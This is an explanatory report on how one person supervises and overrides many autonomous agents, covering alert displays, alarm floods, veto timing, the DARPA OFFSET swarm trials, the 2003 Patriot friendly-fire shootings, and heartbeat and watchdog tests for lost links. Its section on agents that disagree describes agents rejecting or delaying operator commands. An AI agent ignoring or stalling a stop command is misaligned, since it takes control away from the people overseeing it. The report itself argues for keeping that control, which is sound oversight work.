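An exception-based display draws attention only to agents that aren't working normally. Operators of uncrewed aircraft once had to remember to check health readings repeatedly against a manufacturer's checklist while they flew the mission. *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* describes a revised display that marked faults in orange or red.

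Lewis and colleagues tested such a display with 30 people, who each supervised six simulated search robots in three 15-minute sessions. One session had no alarms, so people had to spot stuck robots from the map and camera images. In another, a panel listed the status of every robot and all current faults. In the third, the panel showed one fault at a time, in order of arrival, and revealed the next only after the person had dealt with the current one.

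| Alarm display | Total delay in attending to faults | Total delay in attending to visible victims |
|---|---|---|
| No alarms | 1,210 s | 1,559 s |
| All faults listed | 933 s | 1,303 s |
| One fault at a time | 1,120 s | 1,548 s |

The full list clearly beat having no alarms. It also shortened the delay for victims, probably because people spent less time looking for stuck robots, but the number of victims they found did not change.

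People reached victims significantly later when the display showed one fault at a time than when it showed the full list, and they gained little over having no alarms. The two displays were predicted to do equally well, because every fault took the same effort to fix and the order should not have mattered. Lewis and colleagues point out that a single alarm gives almost no information about the rest of the team, so people have to rebuild their awareness with each new robot.

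An exception display also depends on the software detecting the exception. If the software has high confidence in a wrong route, the vehicle's own checks may find no fault, and its icon will show no alert. An overseer who has seen only the exceptions may then know too little about normal operation to notice the error.

### Ranking the alerts

When several agents need help, the software can put the most important first. Lewis and colleagues re-examined the 2012 experiment by Chien and colleagues, in which 30 people supervised eight robots with faults that took different times to fix. People fixed an average of 17.8 faults when they could see the full list and choose, and 17.0 when the software showed them only the fault that was quickest to fix. In theory, enforcing the shortest-first order should have produced better results than letting people choose.

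After selecting a robot with a victim in view, people took 23% longer to mark the victim under the shortest-first rule than with free choice, a difference just short of statistical significance. Under order of arrival they took 50% longer, a significant difference. Lewis and colleagues treat marking time as a sign of awareness because people have to understand the robot's surroundings before they can place the mark. They suggest that people either lost efficiency when they could not choose the next robot or resisted an order that conflicted with their own plans.

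Overseers still missed more victims under free choice, an average of 15 compared with 13 under shortest-first and 11 under order of arrival. Choosing robots may have distracted them from the search. The best design therefore depends partly on whether the overseer's main job is to keep the agents running or to look at what they find.

Crandall and Cummings's guided mode ranks the vehicles but leaves the choice to the person. Eight of their 12 participants liked it best, and eight liked automatic mode least. Several people said the highlighting drew their attention to a vehicle they might otherwise have missed. Participants followed the suggestions about 60% of the time. When no suggestions were shown, 50% of choices matched what the software would have suggested.

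It was sensible to ignore some of the advice. The software had calculated the best order from an earlier study, but a computer upgrade had since made the mouse's scroll wheel more sensitive. People could now find places on the map much faster, so the recommended order was no longer the best. Since such a small change made the order outdated, an operator should expect a new vehicle model or a software update to do the same, and should let the overseer depart from the list.

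### Agents that show their intentions and confidence

Designers can also have each agent display what it is doing, why, and what it expects to happen, which researchers call transparency. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviews 17 experiments, in which transparency generally helped, but not consistently. It helped mainly when people were judging an agent's proposals or supervising agents they could correct, and less when they could only watch. In most of the studies that measured workload, the extra information did not increase it.

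The content of the information can affect the overseer's awareness. In one experiment, nuclear control-room operators reported better awareness when the automation's messages explained which equipment had failed and why. Messages that covered only the failure did not help. In another, adding a robot's reason for turning, such as avoiding a collision, made no difference to awareness. Twelve of the 17 studies used people with no expertise in the task, so the results may not carry over to professional overseers.

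*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) reports a larger test with 131 students. On each of 200 simulated missions, software recommended one of two uncrewed vehicles, and the student accepted the recommendation or chose the other vehicle. The software was right 75% of the time. For half of the missions, the display also showed how the software had scored each vehicle and which conditions, such as rain, it had taken into account.

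With this extra information, students accepted about 91% of the correct recommendations instead of 86%, and they decided about a second faster. But they rejected only 73% of the wrong recommendations, compared with 72% without it, even though the errors were visible in the display as a missing symbol or a wrong number. An explanation can therefore make people more willing to agree without making them much better at catching mistakes.

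About half of the students also saw how confident the software was. "Highly confident" meant that it was right 90% of the time, and "somewhat confident" meant 60%. The labels were accurate but produced no overall benefit. They changed how willing students were to agree with the software, but did not help them tell good advice from bad. When the software was highly confident, students accepted more of its correct advice (91% compared with 87%) but rejected less of its wrong advice (64% compared with 74%).

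These students judged one recommendation at a time and learned after each mission whether they had been right. An overseer of a real fleet has other vehicles to watch and may never find out that a rejected plan would have worked, so the benefits could be smaller in practice.

### Summaries for an overseer who has been away

A summary on return describes what has changed since the overseer last looked at an agent. For vehicle 7, it might read, "Stopped for four minutes behind a lorry, tried one detour, will run out of battery before reaching the depot." This would save the overseer from having to work out what happened from a map and a camera image.

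The evidence on how to display agents' activity is indirect. In one set of experiments that van de Merwe and colleagues review, awareness improved when the display showed an aircraft's previous, present or planned flight path. But when Skraaning and Jamieson gave nuclear operators separate displays of the automation's past and current activities, awareness did not improve, and the operators detected fewer irregularities in the plant. A short account of each vehicle's activity beside it on the map is therefore probably safer than a full log on another screen, which takes time to read and draws attention away from the fleet.

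A summary can also pass on the agent's mistakes. If vehicle 7 has misidentified a closed road as a parked lorry, the summary will repeat the error in a form that is easy to believe. Showing the camera image beside the text lets the overseer check it.

### Alarm floods

All of these displays stop being useful if alerts arrive faster than a person can handle them. Industrial control rooms have faced this problem for decades, because a single failure, such as a pump stopping, can set off alarms on everything connected to it. Operators then have to find the original cause among dozens of alarms.

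Two documents set the usual limits on alarm rates. EEMUA 191, a guide from a British-based association of industrial equipment users, rates an average of less than one alarm every ten minutes in steady operation as very likely acceptable, one every five minutes as manageable, one every two minutes as probably too demanding, and more than one a minute as very likely unacceptable. ISA-18.2, a standard from the International Society of Automation, similarly lists about 150 alarms a day per operator as acceptable and about 300 as the most manageable. It counts more than ten alarms in ten minutes as a flood and recommends that floods take up less than 1% of the time.

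These figures come from plants such as refineries, and an alert about a delivery robot may be quicker to handle than one about a reactor. They are still useful for fleets because they are per operator, not per machine, which an engineer tuning the alerts on a single vehicle can easily overlook.

Suppose a vehicle raises an alert every 100 minutes on average. Its engineers then lower the alert threshold, so that it reports weaker signs of trouble, and the alerts now come every 20 minutes. For someone watching that vehicle alone, the change is barely noticeable. For someone watching a fleet with the new setting, it is much bigger:

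| Vehicles per overseer | Average gap between alerts before | Average gap between alerts after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 minutes | 20 minutes |
| 10 | 10 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 50 | 2 minutes | 24 seconds |

With ten vehicles, the rate of alerts goes from acceptable to probably too demanding for the overseer. With fifty, if each alert takes 30 seconds to handle, the overseer can't keep up even by doing nothing else.

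Most of the extra alerts will also be false, because real problems are rare. If ten of 1,000 trips have a real problem, a strict threshold might catch eight of them and give false alarms on 1% of the other trips. That is about 18 alerts, almost half of them real. A looser threshold might catch nine or ten but give false alarms on 10% of the other trips. That is about 108 alerts, fewer than one in ten of them real. The overseer would have to read six times as many alerts to catch one or two more problems.

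People respond to frequent false alarms by ignoring alarms. *Humans and Automation* says that false alarms are a common reason people stop using automation, and that designers often set the threshold without considering how rare the real problem is. An overseer who has dismissed ninety false alarms may well dismiss a real one, in which case the looser threshold catches fewer problems than the strict one.

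A fleet operator can avoid overloading the overseer by limiting alerts to the number that person can handle. If one person can handle an alert every five minutes and watches 50 vehicles, each vehicle can raise one only about every four hours. Weaker warnings can go into a log or change the colour of an icon without making a sound. The software can also combine alerts that share a cause, so that ten vehicles stuck behind the same road closure produce one alert.

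## How one person commands and overrides a group

The number of agents one person can manage depends partly on how many agents each command can reach. If fifty drones are in the air and a storm is approaching, an overseer can recall them all in seconds with one command, but recalling them individually could take longer than the storm takes to arrive.

### How effort grows with the group

Sycara and Lewis, in *Human Control Strategies for Multi-Robot Teams*, classify commands with a notation from computer science that describes how work grows with the size of a problem. Here n is the number of robots:

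- O(1): one command covers the whole group, whatever its size. For example, the overseer draws a search area on a map and the aircraft divide it among themselves.
- O(n): the overseer commands each robot separately, so the effort grows in proportion to their number. An example is setting the points on each aircraft's route.
- O(>n): the overseer has to coordinate the robots with one another, so the effort grows faster than their number. An example is timing several aircraft's routes so that they all attack at once.

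As with the two robots pushing a box, a change to one robot's orders can force changes to the others'. Suppose each command takes ten seconds and each pair of coordinated robots needs one adjustment. A group of n robots has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which gives these totals:

| Robots | One group command | Separate commands | One adjustment per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 s | 50 s | 1 min 40 s |
| 10 | 10 s | 1 min 40 s | 7 min 30 s |
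| 50 | 10 s | 8 min 20 s | 3 h 24 min |

Real tasks may need fewer adjustments than this, or more if each adjustment disrupts the previous one. Sycara and Lewis expect this form of control to be extremely difficult even with a few robots. Hiring more overseers helps when the robots work independently, because each person can oversee some of them. It helps less when the robots depend on one another, because the overseers then have to coordinate too.

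One person can command a group with little effort because the robots coordinate among themselves. In some teams, they divide up the jobs by exchanging messages, but this becomes prohibitively slow as the team grows. In a swarm, each robot instead follows simple rules about its neighbours, such as keeping a fixed distance and matching their speed. This works at any size, but the designers fix the swarm's behaviour in advance, so it is hard for an overseer to change during a mission.

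Sycara and Lewis describe an experiment in which 32 people steered a simulated swarm that was gathering information. Some drew a rectangle around a set of robots and changed what those robots did. Others placed beacons that attracted or repelled any robot nearby. In open ground, both groups did worse than an autonomous algorithm written for the task. As obstacles and walls made the surroundings more complex, the algorithm suited them less well, and the people who selected robots did better than it did.

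### Approving plans and vetoing them

Under management by consent, the overseer is "in the loop" and must approve each plan, while under management by exception, the overseer is "on the loop" and has a limited time to veto it. In both cases, the agent works out the plan and the overseer only accepts or rejects it.

The Patriot, a US Army system for shooting down aircraft and missiles, can run in semi-automatic or automatic mode. Hawley (2017) explains in *Patriot Wars* that an operator must authorise each shot in semi-automatic mode, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it.

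Under both methods, the time needed to check every plan grows in proportion to the number of plans. Suppose five drones propose detours at the same moment and each plan takes ten seconds to check. Under consent, the last drone hovers for 50 seconds awaiting an answer. Under exception, with the 30-second veto period that Cummings and Mitchell used in their simulation, the overseer has time to check three plans, and the other two drones take their detours unchecked. A longer veto period would allow more checks, but every drone would wait longer, which would remove much of the advantage over consent.

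Under management by exception, a drone also treats silence as approval, even if the overseer sent a veto that never arrived. A drone that detects that its link is down should therefore not treat silence as approval.

### Plays, goals and limits

A play is a predefined group action that the overseer can call by name. In Oregon State University's *How many robots can a single human supervise?*, the robotics researcher Julie Adams compares the overseer to an American football quarterback, who picks a play and adjusts it slightly for the weather and the other team.

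Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, describe a play-based system built for DARPA's OFFSET programme. When the commander orders surveillance of a building, the software picks nearby drones with suitable cameras. Each drone plans its own route, and another can replace it when its battery runs low. The commander can also specify particular robots or a labelled group. Before a mission, the team can assemble many plays into a plan, and the commander starts each phase with a single action.

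Plays work badly when the situation isn't in the playbook, or when the software lacks a fact that the commander knows. Some OFFSET exercises mixed real drones with simulated ones, and the software assigned both kinds to the same jobs. Once, the commander had orders to launch only simulated drones, because launching a real one could have endangered the safety crew. The commander had to pick out the simulated drones individually, so what was normally a single command became a task that grew with the number of drones. The commander reported feeling "red lined" when doing this continually.

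An overseer can also set a goal or limits and let the agents choose how to act within them. TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* describes a test in Sweden in January 2026. People drew the map, set the mission's parameters and pressed a button to start it. The drone found several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, and dropped an explosive on it. A pilot stood by with a continuous connection but did not step in.

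Preset limits on a drone's attacks exclude only what someone thought to exclude. If a farmer drives a tractor into the permitted area and the drone mistakes it for a military vehicle, the map boundary does not protect the farmer. Jamming the control link does not stop a drone that can operate without it, but once the link is lost, nobody can withdraw the drone's permission to attack.

The Pentagon wants commanders to be able to set such goals in ordinary language. Its Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator is software meant to let one operator direct many kinds of uncrewed vehicle. DIU (2026), the Pentagon unit that launched the competition to build it, wants it to turn voice, text and touch into machine action. According to ExecutiveGov's *DOW's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead*, a commander would specify the effects, limits, timing and priorities. Spoken orders are quick to give but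 can be vague. "Stay away from the school" gives no distance, so the software would need to show its interpretation on a map before any vehicle moved.

### One commander and a hundred robots

OFFSET is the best-documented attempt to have one person command a large group of real robots. According to *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), DARPA held field exercises about every six months, mostly at military sites built to resemble towns. *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (2023) describes one team's system, which was meant to let a single operator deploy up to 250 vehicles. To afford so many, the team used small commercial robots costing no more than $3,900 each.

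The commander wore a virtual-reality headset and saw the robots on a three-dimensional model of the town. The robots searched for printed tags that stood for civilians, enemies, explosives and other objects. Some tags could disable a robot that came too close. Printed tags are easier to recognise than real people or bombs, so a commander in a real operation would probably face more doubtful sightings.

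At the final exercise, in November 2021, Adams and colleagues measured the workload of two commanders over 12 shifts. A chest strap recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, a microphone recorded speech, and a meter recorded noise. Every five seconds, software combined these readings into a workload estimate from 0 to 100. A score of 60 or more counted as overload, and 25 or less as too little work.

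The average was about 47. Of 12,181 usable estimates, 377 (3.1%) were in the overload range, and none showed too little work. The busiest shift was a visitors' day, when the team wanted to keep as many robots moving as possible. That day, 7.7% of the estimates showed overload, as did 16% of those from the first 35 minutes, while the visitors watched.

The team had 91 real robots ready that day, and the commander deployed 74 of them in those 35 minutes. The team then added 30 simulated robots, and the commander deployed 103 different vehicles. That total includes simulated robots and does not show how many vehicles were moving at once. The next day, the commander had more than 100 simulated vehicles on tasks at the same time, and the workload stayed mostly in the normal range.

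The form of the commands seems to have mattered more than the number of robots. Adams found that a commander's workload rose while preparing a play and dropped after sending it, whereas starting a ready-made mission plan made no visible difference. On the visitors' day, many robots blocked one another's paths after launch. A commander would normally wait for the robots to resolve this themselves, but this one sent extra commands to get them moving sooner, and workload rose.

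The longest continuous overload lasted four minutes and 15 seconds. It happened during a shift when the mobile network kept failing and the commander was struggling to get commands through to 30 simulated vehicles. A faulty control system can therefore overload a commander even when hardly any real robots are moving.

These results have several weaknesses. Both commanders had helped develop the system, so they knew it far better than an ordinary operator would. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers estimated visual workload using a model of a different task. The noise meter often failed, and stress probably raised some estimates of physical effort. The commanders also had help from other people, who watched for danger and changed the batteries. The study shows that two experts could command a large swarm without constant overload, but it did not test whether they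 would have done better with fewer robots.

Newer trials have attracted attention for the number of drones involved, but their organisers have published little about the operators. China's military reported that one soldier could control more than 200 drones, according to Rediff's *One operator, 200 drones* (2026). In January 2026 the company Auterion had one operator direct three armed drones at three targets at once, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Auterion Demonstrates One-Operator Drone Swarm Strike in U.S. Live-Fire Test* (2026). Dstl, the British defence ministry's research laboratory, delivered a swarm of eight aircraft that soldiers commanded as a group during eight weeks of experiments.

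An earlier British Army trial compared two forms of command. With one system, the operator gave four drones their missions individually. With the other, the operator tasked six drones that flew autonomous missions. RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* argues that "single operator, multi-platform" describes current technology better than "swarm", a word it reserves for drones that respond together to new situations.

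Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) reports that the Pentagon announced progress on its orchestrator on 19 November 2026. In live tests, evaluators are checking whether each company's software reduces the operator's workload, among other things. The Pentagon plans to publish the results when the competition ends. If they include workload at different fleet sizes, they could fill some of the gaps that OFFSET left.

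### The time an override takes

An override is a command that stops or changes something an agent is already doing. It has four parts: the overseer notices the problem, decides what to do and sends the command, and the command then takes effect. It prevents the harm only if:

noticing + deciding + sending + taking effect < time until harm

A drone flying at 15 metres per second towards a crane 450 metres away would reach it in 30 seconds. If noticing the danger takes the overseer 10 seconds, deciding what to do 8, sending the command 2 and braking 5, the drone stops with 5 seconds to spare. If the overseer spends the first 10 seconds helping another drone, the command comes too late.

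Suppose several drones are flying side by side towards the crane, and the overseer has to stop each one separately, which takes O(n) commands for n drones. The third drone stops in time, after 29 seconds, but the fourth would need 31, so the overseer can save only three, however many are in danger. A single command to the whole group would save them all.

Noticing a problem is often the slowest part of an override. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, people with their own robots and no prompts took 103 seconds on average to mark a victim. That time included locating the victim on the map, but it still shows how unrealistic a 10-second allowance can be for someone watching many screens. Designers should therefore use times measured from busy overseers, including the slow ones, rather than from people expecting a fault.

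The time needed to send a command includes the time the operator takes to find the right button and the network delay, which robotaxi companies measure for their own vehicles. The time the command then takes to have an effect depends on the machine's physics, since a heavy car needs longer to stop than a small robot.

The overseer can save time by pausing an agent first and deciding afterwards. In the crane example, an immediate Hold would remove the decision time and leave 13 seconds to spare instead of 5. This works only if pausing is safe and the overseer can use Hold without having to justify every false alarm.

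A team can notice a problem and decide what to do, yet be unable to send the command, as happened during one OFFSET shift. In strong winds, the commander launched the mission plan at 13:31, and an older type of drone began falling out of the sky almost immediately. Team members urged the commander to recall those drones, but the display was receiving no position data, and the commander could not issue commands until the data returned. The recall began at 13:37.

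### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Patriot operators had both an engage button and an override in front of them (MIT OpenCourseWare, 2004). Raytheon, the manufacturer, described Patriot as automated with a human override, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*.

US Patriot units carried out 11 engagements during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, Hawley (2007) reports that nine were successful shots at ballistic missiles. The other two destroyed friendly aircraft and killed three airmen.

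The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* explains that the Patriot unit mistook it for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The Patriot crew's rules allowed them to fire in self-defence. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that there was no single cause, and that the failure of the aircraft's identification equipment had contributed. The equipment had seemed to the Tornado's crew to be working normally (FlightGlobal, 2004), so they had no reason to expect friendly fire.

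Commanders then tried to add a second check. They kept Patriot in automatic mode but put its launchers on standby, so it could not fire until somebody made a launcher ready. Interference later created a false ballistic missile on the radar, and the officer directing several units ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the officer only wanted to prepare. But the units were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor found no ballistic missile, but its seeker found a US Navy F/A-18, and the interceptor destroyed it.

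An operator could have stopped either shot, or even aborted a missile in flight, but someone first had to notice that the identification was wrong even though the screen showed an incoming missile. Hawley found that Patriot crews worked in a culture of reacting quickly and trusting the system without question. Major General Michael Vane, who asked for Hawley's investigation, described the job as almost 24 hours of boredom followed by "one minute of panic". Earlier tests had revealed that Patriot sometimes misidentified aircraft, but the crews' training did not cover this, so they lacked the knowledge they needed to override the system in that minute.

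The second shooting also shows that an override can fail because someone lifts it by mistake. The officer gave what he thought was a preparatory order, but it removed the last barrier to firing. Separate controls for preparing a launcher and permitting it to fire would have made that mistake harder to make, as would a display that clearly showed the units were in automatic mode.

### Stopping one agent or all of them

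Putting every launcher on standby was a group stop, which is an O(1) command. A group stop is best when many agents share a fault, when harm is imminent, or when the overseer can't tell which agent is causing the problem. Stopping a single agent is better when the problem is clearly confined to it, because the others can continue.

If one drone in a fleet of fifty has a damaged camera, the overseer can stop that drone and lose only its work. Stopping all fifty would interrupt the whole fleet's work, and if the overseer then had to spend 30 seconds checking each drone before it restarted, the checks would take 25 minutes. But if a bad software update has affected all fifty, stopping them one at a time leaves most of them flying with the fault while the overseer works through the list.

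A good control system also lets the overseer stop part of a fleet, such as every drone in one street or every drone with the new software. In OFFSET, the commander could stop one robot or end a play for all the robots carrying it out. These groups have to exist before an emergency because choosing fifty drones by hand takes too long.

Stopping can cause harm. If a car stops on a railway crossing, a train may hit it. Sending every aircraft home at once can also congest the airspace. The OFFSET drones had batteries that lasted only 10 to 20 minutes and shared a cramped launch area, where many had already blocked one another after taking off. "Stop all" should therefore make each agent do something suitable for where it is, such as clearing the crossing before it halts.

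Stopping is also dangerous when the agents are protecting people. After the second friendly-fire shooting by a Patriot unit, the US Air Force prohibited Patriot units from firing without its specific authorisation. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly to wait for authorisation, and Hawley describes the decision as taking Patriot out of the fight. Luckily, no more ballistic missiles came. If they had, stopping the whole group to prevent another friendly-fire death could have left soldiers undefended.

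### Checking that the command worked

An overseer who presses "stop" cannot assume that the agent has stopped. The command may not reach the agent, or the agent may receive it and fail to obey. Adams and colleagues counted the OFFSET robots with assigned tasks separately from the active ones because a real robot could accept a task and then fail to carry it out. During one shift, the commanders ordered several drones to launch and only some did.

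The best confirmation that an agent has stopped is a measurement of what it is doing, such as zero speed and an applied brake for a car, or a steady position for a drone. A message that the agent has received the command is useful but weaker. After a group stop, the display should name the agents that haven't confirmed. If 48 of 50 drones have confirmed, the overseer needs to see which two haven't, in order to try another way of stopping them or warn people nearby.

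The measurement also has to be recent. During one network problem, an OFFSET commander estimated that the displayed positions were at least half a minute old, and described the team as "flying blind". A drone moving at 15 metres per second travels 450 metres in that time. The display should show how old its information is. If a drone has stopped but still appears to be moving, the overseer may send an unnecessary second command. It is worse if a moving drone still appears parked, because the overseer may think the danger has passed.

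### When the agent disagrees

Some agents can reject or change a person's instructions. The OFFSET software could discard route points the commander had placed too close together, or reroute a ground robot along a road. This is usually helpful, since the robot may know about an obstacle the commander can't see. But the commander may know something the robot doesn't, such as that people are working on that road.

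The designer has to decide in advance whether the operator or the agent prevails when they disagree. An agent can be allowed to reject advice about a route if it reports what it is doing instead and why. It should not be allowed to reject a stop command, because people usually need that command most when they think the agent's judgement is wrong. The agent can still choose how to stop. A car on a railway crossing should move clear before it halts, but it should not continue its journey because it has calculated that stopping is unnecessary. The choice of how to stop also needs a time limit, or the agent could delay indefinitely while it looks for a better place.

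Two people can also give conflicting commands. Both OFFSET commanders shared the final shift, and neither could see a play the other was preparing until it had gone out. They divided the town between them and talked when they worked near the boundary. One thought sharing had lowered the workload, while the other thought it had raised it, partly because it was hard to tell whose command had caused something near the middle. A clear division of the area or the fleet can settle who is in charge of ordinary commands. Either person should still be able to stop any agent, and no one should restart it until both know why it stopped.

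### Control and blame

The case for keeping a human on the loop is strongest when waiting for approval would be dangerous. Hawley criticizes how the Army used Patriot, but he accepts that a high level of automation is necessary when many ballistic missiles arrive together, because people approving each shot could be overwhelmed. Keeping the human on the loop also makes large groups practical. An OFFSET commander could not have run a hundred robots while approving every turn, but could start a plan, watch for trouble and step in when the robots stayed stuck.

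Critics object that a veto can make a person responsible for events they had little chance of changing. After the F/A-18 was shot down, an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who had ordered the launchers to ready status, because he had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair because the board had judged the evidence with hindsight and the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. He also says that the military requires "positive human control" of such weapons but has never clearly defined it, and that in practice it can mean little more than having somebody at the console. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air defence systems, examines the operator's role in the Patriot cases and in the shooting down of three airliners.

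The objection that a human veto is empty is convincing when the overseer lacks the time, information or training to use it, but some agents move slowly and some faults are easy to see. A company can test whether its overseers' veto works by staging faults without warning in a realistic simulator, while they handle their normal number of agents, and counting how often they prevent the harm. The faults have to be unfamiliar, because in tests of later Patriot software, Hawley still saw errors like those of 2003, particularly when events departed from the script.

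If overseers usually fail such a test, the company should give them fewer agents, more time or better training, or treat the agents as fully automatic and restrict what they may do. Hawley similarly concluded about Patriot that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated. Responsibility for its mistakes then belongs mainly to the people who designed it and chose to use it that way.

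## How an agent detects that a signal has failed

An overseer whose screen stops updating can phone a colleague to find out what is wrong. An agent has only the signals that reach it, so its designers have to build in tests that show when one has failed. A signal can fail in four ways, and each needs a different test:

- **Absent:** nothing arrives. A building comes between a drone and its pilot's antenna, and the commands stop. A timer that measures the gap since the last message catches this.
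- **Late:** the message arrives after the moment it was meant for. A remote operator tells a stopped robotaxi that it may pull out, but the network delays the message by eight seconds, and by then a cyclist is alongside. The car can catch this by comparing the sending time in the message with its own clock.
- **Stale:** the message arrives promptly, but its content is old. A software agent asks how many items are in stock and immediately gets a figure saved the day before. The agent has to check the age of the figure, not of the reply.
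- **Wrong:** a fresh message arrives on time with false content. An altimeter reports that an aircraft at 2,000 feet is on the ground. No clock can catch this, so the agent has to compare the reading with something else.

### Heartbeats, timeouts and watchdogs

A heartbeat is a short message that one machine sends another at regular intervals to show that it is running and connected. A timeout is the longest gap the receiver accepts. Jung and Nag, in *Automated Management of Small Unmanned Aircraft System Communications and Navigation Contingency*, describe how drone operators used both in NASA flight demonstrations in Reno and Corpus Christi in 2019. With a typical timeout of five seconds, the process works like this:

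1. The ground station sends a heartbeat. The drone receives it, sets a timer to five seconds and sends back an acknowledgement.
2. The timer counts down until the next heartbeat arrives, then starts again from five.
3. If the timer reaches zero, the drone treats the link as lost and flies back to its launch point.

The ground station needs its own timer, because a link can fail in only one direction. A drone with a broken transmitter may receive every command but send nothing back. Jung and Nag therefore recommend a separate test for each direction. For data from the drone, the operator sets a minimum data rate and a maximum round-trip delay, and the link counts as lost if the rate stays below the minimum for longer than that delay. This also catches a link that still works but is too slow to be useful. The receiver acknowledges a message only after checking that it arrived intact, so a corrupted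 message counts as missing.

A second, longer timeout can separate a brief interruption from a lasting one. In the demonstrations, a drone was to land if it had received no acknowledgement of its data for 30 seconds, no command for 300 seconds, or no adequate position for 10 seconds. It makes sense that the position limit is the shortest, because a drone needs to know where it is to carry out its lost-link procedure.

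The news of a failure also has to reach everyone who needs it. Operators reported 116 abnormal situations in the demonstrations, some of them staged, but only 33 triggered a contingency plan in the traffic-management system. A pilot who lost contact with a drone told the director of flight operations, who then told the traffic service. Jung and Nag recommend that pilots and traffic services agree on one definition of a lost link, so that their software can detect it without waiting for someone to report it.

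A heartbeat tests the connection between two machines, while a watchdog timer tests the program inside one of them. The program resets the timer each time it completes a cycle of work. If the program freezes, the timer runs out and a separate circuit restarts the computer or shuts off whatever the program was controlling. The reset should come only after the program has read its sensors and updated its plan. Otherwise, a program stuck halfway through a cycle could keep resetting the timer while doing nothing useful.

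The watchdog also has to be independent of the software it checks. NASA's *Redundant Verification of Critical Command Timing* (1997) describes a spacecraft whose engineers sent it new software without the fix for a defective countdown timer. They had planned an independent watchdog but never installed it. The thrusters kept firing, and the mission ended.

### The command-loss timer

Spacecraft use a very long timeout. A command-loss timer resets to a fixed value, such as a week, whenever the spacecraft receives a command from Earth. NASA's *Onboard Systems* explains that if the timer reaches zero, the software treats the receiver, or another part that handles commands, as broken and tries spare hardware.

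The timer can't identify the cause. The spacecraft's radio may have failed, its antenna may be pointing the wrong way, an antenna on Earth may be out of service, or an engineer may have switched the receiver off by mistake. The response therefore has to work through several possibilities. Morgan's *Fault Protection Techniques in JPL Spacecraft* describes how Cassini, which orbited Saturn, was programmed to do this. It first shut down everything nonessential and put its radio into a known state, then waited 15 hours for engineers to make contact. If no command arrived, it began swapping radio units, pausing for five to seven hours after each group of changes so engineers could try again. Once a command got through, the process stopped and Cassini kept the settings that had worked.

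Most automatic fault responses on these spacecraft stop after a limited number of steps, so that a false alarm can't make them repeat forever. According to Morgan, the command-loss response instead continues until a command arrives. If it stopped too early, engineers might never be able to reach the spacecraft again.

The timer has to be longer than the normal gaps between signals, but shorter than the time the agent can safely go without commands. *Voyager Interstellar Mission* (Matsumoto, 2016) reports that the timer on the two Voyager spacecraft is set to six weeks. The team tries to send a reset every week, but this takes a 70-metre antenna that other missions also need, and usually no antenna is free to listen for confirmation. Several resets can be missed before the six weeks run out.

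A spacecraft can lose contact for more than a day even when nothing is wrong with it. Lazio (2025), in *On the Quantification of the Scientific Productivity of NASA's Deep Space Network*, reports that an equipment failure during the Artemis I moon mission put the whole Goldstone antenna complex in California out of action for 33 hours. Artemis I and the small satellites launched with it also displaced nearly 1,600 hours of antenna time scheduled for science missions. A healthy spacecraft that relied on Goldstone and had a one-day timer would have started swapping its radios unnecessarily.

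But a long timer also means a long wait when the fault is real. In April 1978, Voyager 2's software switched to its spare receiver, which had a failed part. Engineers switched back to the main receiver, but it soon failed too, and no commands could get through. Seven days later, the software switched to the damaged spare again. That receiver picks up only a very narrow band of frequencies, but engineers were still using it decades later. Without the automatic switch, they would have permanently lost control of the spacecraft.

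The switch to spare hardware needs testing under the conditions in which it might happen. NASA's *MPL Uplink Loss Timer Software/Test Errors* (2001) reports that the Mars Polar Lander team didn't check before launch whether the lander could switch to its spare command receiver after landing if the main one had failed during descent.

### Speed and false alarms

A drone can't wait for days, so its designers have to decide how many missed heartbeats count as a lost link. Morgan calls this kind of rule a persistence filter, meaning that the software acts only after it detects the same fault several times in a row.

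Suppose 100 agents each receive a heartbeat every second, and the network loses 5% of messages at random. The software checks each agent in separate three-second windows and raises an alarm if all three heartbeats are missing. The chance of that is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or one in 8,000. The software checks 120,000 windows an hour across the fleet, so it raises about 15 false alarms an hour.

If the software uses five-second windows and requires five misses, the chance of a false alarm falls to one in 3.2 million per window. The fleet goes through 72,000 windows an hour, so it produces a false alarm about once every 44 hours.

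Separate windows miss some runs of lost messages, because a run can begin in one window and end in the next. Software that keeps a running count, and starts again from zero whenever a heartbeat arrives, catches all of them and so gives more false alarms:

| Misses before an alarm | False alarms with separate windows | False alarms with a running count |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15 an hour | 43 an hour |
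| 5 | one every 44 hours | one every 9 hours |

With the running count, the stricter rule takes two seconds longer to detect a real loss, during which a drone flying at 15 metres per second covers another 30 metres. This delay is usually worth accepting to cut false alarms by a factor of 400, unless the drone is close to something it could hit.

These figures hold only if each loss is independent of the last, which is rarely true of radio links. Jung and Nag name interference and blocked lines of sight as causes of lost contact. Both last for a while, so a building that blocks one heartbeat will probably block the next.

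If the network still loses 5% of messages, but in a single ten-second blackout every 200 seconds, each agent has 18 blackouts an hour. Each blackout is long enough to trigger an alarm whether the software waits for three misses or five, so the fleet produces 1,800 alarms an hour in both cases. Only a timeout longer than ten seconds would reduce that number.

Engineers therefore need to know how long the gaps last as well as the average loss. They can record the gaps on real routes and set the timeout just longer than most of the gaps from which the link recovered. A weakening signal can also give early warning. In the NASA demonstrations, a pilot who saw the signal getting weaker could order the drone home before the link failed.

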